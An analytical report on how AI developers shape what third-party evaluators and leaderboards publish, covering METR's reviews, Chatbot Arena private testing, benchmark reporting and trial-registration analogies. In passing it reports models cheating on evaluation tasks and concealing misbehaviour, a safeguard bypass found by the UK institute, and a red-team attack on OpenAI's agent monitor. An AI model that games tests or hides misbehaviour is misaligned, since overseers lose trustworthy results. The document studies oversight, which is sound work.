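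METR also warns its staff not to confirm that they *don't* have access to a model. If they denied having access whenever that was true, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had it, so they have to give the same answer in both cases. This makes the hiring secret, although METR does it to protect its access and prevent leaks.

An AI developer can also hide that it funded the creation of a test. In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. The following month Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that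 Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with the people who wrote the problems.

Some of the mathematicians agreed to contribute to FrontierMath without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Readers who compared AI models on FrontierMath before 20 December did not know that one of the developers had this access.

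The case shows that a developer can get an evaluator to keep their relationship secret, and that the evaluator may later regret the secrecy. No one is known to have hidden a bad grade here, but if o3 had done badly, OpenAI could have left the score out of its announcement, and readers unaware of the partnership would have had less reason to ask for it.

### Reviews of a developer's own report

Anthropic has used a different arrangement for some of its safety work, in which it writes a report on the risks from its models and METR reviews the report. Readers then have both Anthropic's argument and METR's opinion of it.

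The developer could still get a favourable review of a draft and change the report afterwards. METR (2026) guarded against this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic showed METR an unredacted version. METR reviewed drafts from 11 February and 3 March, and promised to publish an updated review if the public version differed in ways that changed its opinion. It also described how its review had changed between drafts. OpenAI had not let METR mention what changed between drafts of the gpt-oss paper.

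In May 2026 METR published an unfavourable review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI systems would automate AI research. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). It thought that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, in October and November 2026.

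These reviews still depend on evidence the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its view, but it didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

A missing review would be easier to notice than a missing evaluation. Once METR has reviewed several of a company's risk reports, readers will know to ask why a later one has no review, even if the company can answer that METR was busy.

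### How other evaluators compare

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications from third-party assessments, and it gives Apollo Research's report on its o1 model as an example. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them. OpenAI also summarizes such tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI chooses which findings to summarize, so readers need the evaluator's own report to see whether the summary is fair.

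The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, states that the group kept control over its methods, which does not mean it controlled the text. The report includes results from an unreleased version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed. The contract excerpts would let OpenAI keep such results secret, so here OpenAI allowed more disclosure than its terms required.

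Government institutes work under separate agreements. OpenAI mentions its work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately from its other outside assessments, so the published excerpts may not apply to them. A government body can also have its own reasons for secrecy, especially when a test involves weapons or hacking. In May 2024 the UK institute published test results for five models, identified only by colour. The public could learn something about AI models in general from the results, but a customer couldn't use them to choose between the five.

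The table compares these arrangements. It shows what the evaluators and developers have done, since most of the contracts are private.

| Evaluator | Who knows of the test before publication | Who approves the text | What comes out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on OpenAI's models | OpenAI and the METR staff involved | OpenAI's communications and legal teams | A report or summary, often on the day of release |
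| METR, on Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic and METR | METR writes it and marks where it relies on non-public evidence | A review, which may be unfavourable |
| METR, without the developer | METR | METR | Whatever METR chooses, after the model's release |
| Apollo Research, on OpenAI's models | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI | A summary in the system card, and sometimes a longer report |
| SecureBio, on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI and SecureBio | OpenAI, if its general policy applied | A summary and full report after the limited release, with results from an unreleased variant |
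| UK AISI | The institute and the developer | Depends on their agreement | Results for named models such as GPT-5.5, and sometimes for unnamed ones |
| US CAISI | The centre and the developer | Depends on their agreement | Reports on some models, including joint ones with the UK institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 |

Only METR has a row in the table in which it alone decides what to publish, but the other evaluators can also test public models on their own. Before a model is released, all of them have little bargaining power.

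### Why developers want to approve reports

Developers tell evaluators things that competitors would like to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that assessors should get only the information they need and should follow confidentiality agreements. Confidentiality can also benefit the public, since a developer that expects every detail to leak will share less or won't invite evaluators at all. METR agrees that developers should be able to share technical information in confidence, and thinks it is reasonable for them to check a report for accidental disclosures.

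An evaluator can usually state a conclusion, such as "We do not think the evidence supports this claim," without revealing trade secrets about how a model works. The exception is a model the developer has not announced, because competitors would learn something just from knowing how capable it is. A developer therefore has a stronger case for delaying publication until the model's release than for controlling the conclusions afterwards.

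Developers also want to prevent mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how much a result can depend on how evaluators run a test. Models performed up to 59% better in a hacking exercise when the UK institute let them use ten times as much text. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded the tasks on which the model had cheated. A developer that knows its model well can spot such errors.

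An evaluator could take comments without giving the developer a veto, or print them beside its own account, as CERT/CC does with software makers. A veto for inaccuracy is also hard to limit to facts. For example, whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success or failure is partly a question of accuracy, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the answer. OpenAI says its review covers both confidentiality and factual accuracy, while METR's informal understanding included only confidential information and intellectual property.

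Who reviews a draft also matters. Lawyers and engineers can find trade secrets in it, but a communications team is responsible for the company's public image, so readers have reason to question the tone of a report that team approved, even if it never asked for a change.

Some details are dangerous to publish. SecureBio found that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards could reliably get genetic sequences past a commercial screening system meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Its summary reports this and adds that the method is already known and inconvenient in practice, but doesn't explain how it works. An evaluator that specializes in biosecurity is at least as well placed as the developer to decide which details to leave out.

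The Forum's principles for a good assessment are methodological rigour, expertise, appropriate access and security. They do not include a right to publish, although the Forum mentions a need for "protocols for sharing findings" that protect commercial information. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators report their methods in detail, subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". If the developer alone decides what counts as such a concern, it can apply the exception to almost anything.

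Payment is a smaller problem than access. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and promises that payment never depends on the results. METR says it doesn't accept money from AI companies and relies on donations, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. An evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer to invite it back, and Farhi and colleagues found in other markets that what matters is who chooses the certifier.

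### Known cuts and suspected ones

The documented cuts to METR's reports are small. They are the three kinds of redaction from the GPT-5 report and the comparison of drafts from the gpt-oss review. METR says neither changed its conclusions, and it was willing to disclose both. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it says it made no change it considered problematic.

OpenAI has also approved or allowed the publication of several unfavourable findings. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. SecureBio found that the model's safeguards refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The UK institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. In October 2026, METR published weaknesses in the system OpenAI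 uses to monitor its own AI agents, which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking. Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise in March. These last two reports concern internal systems that no customer could have tested.

This is evidence that developers don't use their power to block everything embarrassing. It is weaker evidence about how often they block something, because readers see only the reports that were published.

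Suppose evaluators finish 20 tests and developers block the five most alarming reports. Each of the other 15 reports can truthfully state that the developer's review changed no conclusions. The public would see the same 15 reports if the evaluators had finished only 15 tests and the developers had blocked none. Outsiders therefore cannot count the blocked reports, and an evaluator whose contract is confidential may not be free to say that there were any.

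Small signs can then make readers suspicious. METR published only a summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that it could freely publish the parts that depended only on public information. Some readers wondered whether METR was hinting that OpenAI had blocked the rest. That is possible, but METR also published only a summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5, and writing a full report takes time. The wording is equally consistent with METR simply explaining its legal position.

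A gap in an evaluator's publications is weak evidence that a developer blocked a report. METR's list of evaluation reports has no OpenAI model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. But METR tested GPT-5.4 in that period, and OpenAI cites the result in its playbook, including the cheating that cut the estimate by half.

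## Private testing and selective reporting of AI benchmark scores

AI developers can also get private grades from a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena has ranked AI models by users' votes since May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The operator, LMArena (since renamed Arena), turns these "battles" into a score for each model. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its chance of winning a battle between them is

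1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a lead of 10 points should win 51% of these battles, with 50 points 57%, and with 100 points 64%.

Developers can enter unreleased models in Arena. Arena gives each model an anonymous label, collects votes, tells only the developer the score, and then removes the model. A developer can enter several variants at once and withdraw any of them early. Arena lists only publicly available models, so if the developer releases only one variant, the scores of the others stay hidden. Users may notice an unfamiliar name such as "kronus" in a battle, but Arena doesn't tell them who made the model.

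### Counting the hidden models

The most detailed study of this practice is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers analysed records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena removes private tests from the data it releases, so they also ran 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles didn't affect the rankings.

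In this way, *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, which doesn't name Meta, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

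The researchers attributed models to companies based on the models' own answers about who made them. One of the 27 models attributed to Meta named its maker 73 times, but seven did so four times or fewer. Such answers can also be wrong, and several of LMArena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT. The count may also be too low, because the researchers sampled only about 150 battles a day and could not identify the makers of another 14 private models. LMArena disputed many of the researchers' claims but did not challenge the count of 27 in its published reply.

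### What a developer gains by choosing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates a developer that tests several variants and publishes the best score. In the paper's first version, testing 20 variants raised the published score by about 100 points. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the researchers had drawn the scores from a bell curve and that their choice of its width determined the result. A revised simulation of actual battles gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the revised paper still lists 100 points for ten variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

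The estimates differ so much mainly because LMArena simulated identical models, whose scores differ only by luck, while the researchers simulated variants with real differences. The highest-scoring variant in the researchers' simulation is therefore usually one that voters do prefer.

An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* makes it possible to separate the two effects. The typical error in a score based on n votes is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, the appendix estimates the gain from luck at 18 points, using an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The exact figure is 14, close to LMArena's 11.

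The table applies the same method to 27 variants. In its last two rows, the variants' true scores (the ones they would get with unlimited votes) have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value the researchers use for illustration.

| Best of 27 variants | Gain from luck | Gain from picking a variant with a higher true score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, 3,000 votes each | 13 | 0 |
| Identical, 1,000 votes each | 22 | 0 |
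| Different, 3,000 votes each | 4 | 38 |
| Different, 1,000 votes each | 11 | 35 |

Luck adds less when the variants differ, because their true scores largely decide which one ranks first. So LMArena is right that luck has a small effect if there are enough votes. The researchers are also right that testing many variants can add a lot of points, at least if the variants differ as much as they assume.

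LMArena thinks this larger gain is good, because a benchmark should help developers find their best models. The argument has some merit. A bond issuer that shops for ratings hides low grades of the bond it is selling, whereas Meta's hidden scores mostly belonged to models that nobody could use. A customer needs to know how good the released model is, and loses little by not seeing the scores of 26 others.

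Competitors that enter only one model have a stronger complaint. The researchers simulated two families of models, and the one with the lower average score ranked first because its developer could choose among several variants. A reader who used the ranking to compare the two developers' general skill would be misled.

### Two copies of the same model

The researchers also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

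LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary statistical noise. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would end up at least this far apart more than a quarter of the time. But the researchers' point was that a developer can benefit from noise, and here it could have gained four places by keeping the higher score. The intervals were about 20 points either way, which is what roughly 1,000 votes would produce. With 3,000 votes, as in LMArena's estimate, the scores would have varied less by chance, and a developer would have had less to gain by choosing the higher one.

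Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is a little over twice its typical error, so it is probably not all luck. But the size of the gain from selective reporting depends mostly on how much variants usually differ, and one pair is too few to show that.

### Whether some developers had an advantage

The researchers believe that LMArena told only a few preferred developers that they could test several variants. LMArena replied that any developer could do so if it had capacity, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that large companies enter more models because they make more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The researchers say that Cohere entered its private variants for their experiments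 and had never entered any before. Both accounts could be true if some developers didn't know about the public policy.

Private tests also give developers data. Each battle sends a user's request to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep the requests it receives. When the researchers went from testing one variant to testing three, their share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data collected on the leaderboard, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%.

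LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also corrected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. That figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose licence isn't fully open. With those models included, LMArena put the share at 40.9%.

### How the rules have changed

In its reply, LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once, and to keep that label until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label instead, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This label applies to every model that LMArena tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, but the rules now require only "enough" fresh votes and do not specify a number.

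If Arena keeps counting the old votes, fresh votes reduce the effect of luck only gradually. Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants is rated 13 points too high after 3,000 votes. After 2,000 more, its rating will still be about 8 points too high. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the bias at once. Arena can do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards, although it gave no reason.

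Other changes address a problem that arose with Llama 4. Meta entered a version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", that it had customized to appeal to human voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer and announced that it was adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately.

Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a developer publish a score up to two weeks before a model's full release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that the scored and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. It also removes a newly launched model if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it does not stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

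Arena now publishes a list of retired models, which the researchers had asked for. In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, still showed a public model in battles more often if its score was high or uncertain. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing.

The researchers' main proposals were to stop developers from withdrawing scores, cap the number of private variants, and make them disclose how many they had tested. Arena's current rules include none of these. A developer has no control over a model's score once Arena tests it in public, but it can still withhold the scores of all its unreleased variants.

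### Scores that developers publish themselves

Developers also report benchmark scores in the documents they publish with new models. They have more control here than on Arena, because they choose the benchmarks and settings and often run the tests themselves.

Suppose two models are equally good, and each leads on ten of twenty benchmarks. If the first model's developer reports only the ten on which its model leads and two others, readers see that model ahead on ten of twelve. This can happen even if every score is accurate and no test was run more than once.

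When a developer doesn't report a benchmark score, outsiders can't easily tell whether it ran the benchmark and disliked the result or never ran it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) says that developers report an inconsistent set of evaluations and that the resulting gaps are "extremely difficult to define". Anyone with enough money can run the missing benchmark themselves, but only if the developer releases the model.

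Few people seem to check published benchmark scores. Reuel and colleagues combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 98.2% of cases where a model had a score on a benchmark, only one party had reported it. Where more than one organization had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. This doesn't show that developers exaggerate, because the figure doesn't indicate whose score was higher, and some disagreements may be between two outside organizations.

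Different settings could explain many of these disagreements. Test results can depend on the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length and the amount of randomness allowed. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where they could directly compare reports from developers and outsiders, the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' included none.

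These numbers are for a database that volunteers help fill, so some settings may be missing because nobody copied them from the original report. Even so, the published record seldom shows whether a developer chose favourable settings.

Reuel and colleagues also built a system that traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, if someone claims that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the system shows that the score is for accuracy on advanced problems in a version called MATH-500 and comes from a collection of results by the company Artificial Analysis. Another model's "MATH" score might come from different problems or a different way of marking them. The system also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so that readers can find all its scores. Readers can use the system to spot misleading comparisons between published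 scores, but not to find scores that a developer never published.

### Ability, luck or tuning

A model may score high because it is good, because it was lucky, or because its developer tuned it to the test. Evaluators can help tell these apart by repeating the test with fresh votes or new questions of the same kind, and by giving the model a different test of the same skill.

| Main reason for a high score | Same test repeated | Different test of the same skill |
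|---|---|---|
| Ability | Stays high | Stays high |
| Luck | Falls | Falls |
| Tuning to the test | Stays high | Falls |

Arena continually repeats its test, so it can detect lucky scores fairly well. Tuning is harder to detect, because a model designed to please Arena's voters will keep scoring well when the test is repeated.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tried to measure tuning by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles.

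| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's success on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, but didn't improve its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LMArena objected that the result doesn't apply to a leaderboard with human voters, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and uses an AI model as the judge. The researchers point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But the correlation might be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena data.

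The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain was real improvement. A model trained on Arena users' requests may become more helpful with similar requests, a useful ability that MMLU wouldn't measure. Some of the gain could come from repeated questions, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month, but these are too few to explain most of it. A fairer test would use new requests from people who don't use Arena.

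Llama 4 allowed a more direct comparison because LMArena could test the customized and downloadable versions with the same voters. The gap between their scores would show roughly how many points Meta gained from the customization. Outsiders can make this comparison only when a developer's tuned and ordinary versions are both public.

Other evidence of tuning is mostly anecdotal. In a public post reported by The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday use, though it ranked much lower on Arena. He also pointed to small models with little knowledge of the world that ranked near the top. He may have wanted different things from a model than Arena's voters did.

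For most of the scores that Reuel and colleagues collected, the published record doesn't allow either check. It gives a single score from one party, usually without the settings needed to repeat the test, so a reader can't even tell luck from ability.

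## Committing to publish before the result is known

Before a test, an AI developer may be willing to promise that it will publish the result. If it expects to do well, the promise makes a good result more convincing, because readers know they would also have seen a bad one. Once a bad result exists, the developer has a reason to withhold it.

Suppose a developer thinks its model has an 80% chance of passing a safety test. A pass is worth 10 to the developer if readers know it would have had to publish a failure, but only 6 if they don't. A published failure is worth −15, and a hidden one is worth 0. If the developer promises beforehand to publish the result, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. Without the promise, it would hide a failure, so it expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The developer therefore does better by making the promise.

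If the model then fails, getting out of the promise to publish is worth 15 to the developer. The evaluator may agree to withhold the result, since it needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model. As in Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, the two can renegotiate any contract that only they can enforce. If readers expect this, they won't treat a pass as worth 10, so a developer that hopes to pass also benefits from a promise it can't escape.

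A promise to publish is worthless if the developer makes it after seeing the result, because only developers with good results would make it then. The same problem arises if the developer has already run a similar test in private. A developer can avoid suspicion by committing to publish the results of a series of tests that includes models it hasn't built yet. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that companies used internally, had a suitable format. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

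### The parts of a binding promise

A promise to publish needs several parts, because each leaves a gap that another has to close:

- *A public register of tests.* The evaluator lists each test before it starts, so outsiders can ask about a result that never appears.
- *A fixed protocol.* The evaluator states in advance what it will measure and what will count as a failure. Otherwise it could measure many things and report the most flattering.
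- *A publication date.* Without one, a report can stay "in preparation" for years and nobody has broken a promise.
- *Limits on redaction.* The developer may need to remove some details, but it could empty the report if it alone decided which.
- *An outside enforcer.* Someone who isn't a party to the contract must be able to insist on publication, even if both parties would rather forget the test.

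### Drug trials

Medicine has used most of these parts for about twenty years, so there is evidence on how well they work. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States submit their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with the protocols they wrote beforehand. The FDA therefore sees trials that may never appear in the medical journals doctors rely on.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what the journals had published.

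| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Positive results appeared in 94% of the published trials, but in only 51% of the trials in the FDA's data. The journals also made the drugs look about a third more effective. The drugs' advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations of patients' scores in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

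For the published trials, the FDA's data gave an advantage of 0.37. Roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference therefore came from leaving trials out, and the other 0.04 came from reporting the published trials more favourably than the FDA did. Publishing every trial would have removed only the 0.06.

In 2005, the editors of leading medical journals began refusing to publish any trial that started after 1 July of that year unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The editors were not party to the contract between a company and its researchers, but they controlled publication in their journals, which both wanted. The main American register grew from about 13,000 trials to nearly 23,000 between May and October, as Zarin, Tse and Ide reported in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005).

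The rule made the existence of trials public but did not require anyone to publish the results. A 2007 American law set a deadline for reporting the results of many trials, normally one year after researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any. Companies complied more often than universities, so neglect, rather than a wish to hide bad news, probably explains many of the missing results.

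Even when results appear on time, researchers may have switched the outcomes they report. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, it has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten independent measures. Researchers who choose the main measure after seeing the results can report a success. A registered protocol lets readers catch this, but only if somebody compares it with the paper.

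*COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring 58 misreported trials in real time* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading journals with those the researchers had specified in advance. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about serious discrepancies in 58 of the trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. On average, the papers reported 76% of the main outcomes specified in advance and added more than five others without saying they were new. The journals had endorsed rules against switching outcomes, but checking and correcting papers was more work than refusing unregistered trials.

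In a 2022 follow-up to the antidepressant study, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, compared with about one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. They overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. That is a large improvement, but the study can't show how much of it came from the new rules, because some of the trials began before the rules took effect and companies were also under more public pressure by then.

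### Papers accepted before the results

Some scientific journals agree to publish a paper before anyone has collected the data. For these *registered reports*, the journal bases its decision on the question and the method. Researchers have to follow the plan they submitted, but a more exciting result doesn't improve their chance of publication.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

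The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because someone doubted the original findings. Researchers may also choose this format for risky ideas. Among the registered reports that weren't repeats, 50% had positive results, so repeats explain little of the gap in positive results.

If 44% of all psychology studies had positive results and all of those were published, a rough calculation suggests that only about 3% of the negative results could have been published as negative for the literature to be 96% positive. Even if ordinary papers tested much safer hypotheses, and 70% of studies had positive results, that share would be only about 10%. The other negative results would have been left unpublished or turned into positive ones.

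### Setting the threshold for an AI model

A fixed protocol matters for AI evaluations because developers often decide how much capability counts as dangerous. When METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, it asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not tell METR what they were, why it chose them or how it registered them.

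OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. If a developer's rule is that a model is dangerous once it beats experts on three tests, o3 qualifies. If the rule is four, it doesn't. Readers who don't know the rule can't tell whether the developer chose it before or after seeing the scores. (OpenAI says that it also considers other evidence, so its actual rule may not be this simple.)

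METR thinks developers should ideally publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. This is difficult when better tests keep appearing, so METR suggests a compromise in which developers update the thresholds but show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. A developer that wants to keep a threshold temporarily secret could publish a hash of it, as Anthropic does for software flaws.

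These suggestions don't give an evaluator a right to publish. METR made them in a review that OpenAI had to approve.

### Standards without a right to publish

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for third-party assessments. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers*. The non-profit laboratory Transluce will use it to document the conditions of a six-week assessment at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff can use, so an evaluator can document its conditions under AEF-1 while accepting serious restrictions. The standard can't override a contract, and an evaluator has a right to publish only if the developer grants it.

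In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller system, with standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Auditors would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public could get a summary or a redacted version. The paper's summary says that auditors and companies "can" publish these versions, which falls short of giving auditors a right to publish when the company objects.

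Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body could punish an auditor that agreed to suppress a report. It would do less to stop a developer from blocking a report over its auditor's objections, unless customers or governments insisted on audits.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default, describe their methods and uncertainty, and disclose conflicts of interest. It recommends separate versions of a report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, so that evaluators can report a dangerous finding without teaching people how to exploit it. This is useful guidance on what to redact, but it gives evaluators no right to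 publish, and an evaluator whose contract forbids disclosure can't follow much of it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent observers evaluate its most powerful models from inside the company. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would give outside evaluators similar access. These *embedded evaluators* can learn much more than evaluators who only send questions to a model, but access doesn't by itself give them a right to publish.

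Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what these evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters reported this in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR publicly proposed that developers allow timely publication and let evaluators disclose any redactions or limits on access.

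#### Anthropic's terms

A day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This arrangement comes closest to a right to publish, and it doesn't depend on the result.

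METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had weaker protection. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to under the previous terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers would not have seen a review that Anthropic vetoed.

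The new rights don't cover every evaluator. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR in the third. Second-tier evaluators get less information than METR but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. First-tier evaluators do narrower investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review, but it can block publication of the review itself.

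#### OpenAI's terms

In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix the problems they find before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, according to the terms quoted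 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research calls the right to explain these limits publicly "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Transluce controls the text of its own report, although OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee gets the unredacted report. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the organization being assessed, so it is a weaker enforcer than someone with no ties to OpenAI.

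The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is the largest gap in Transluce's terms. If a model did so badly that OpenAI never released it, Transluce could tell the committee but not the public.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge, because none gives evaluators the same access as employees. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

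The table compares the publication rights under these standards and agreements.

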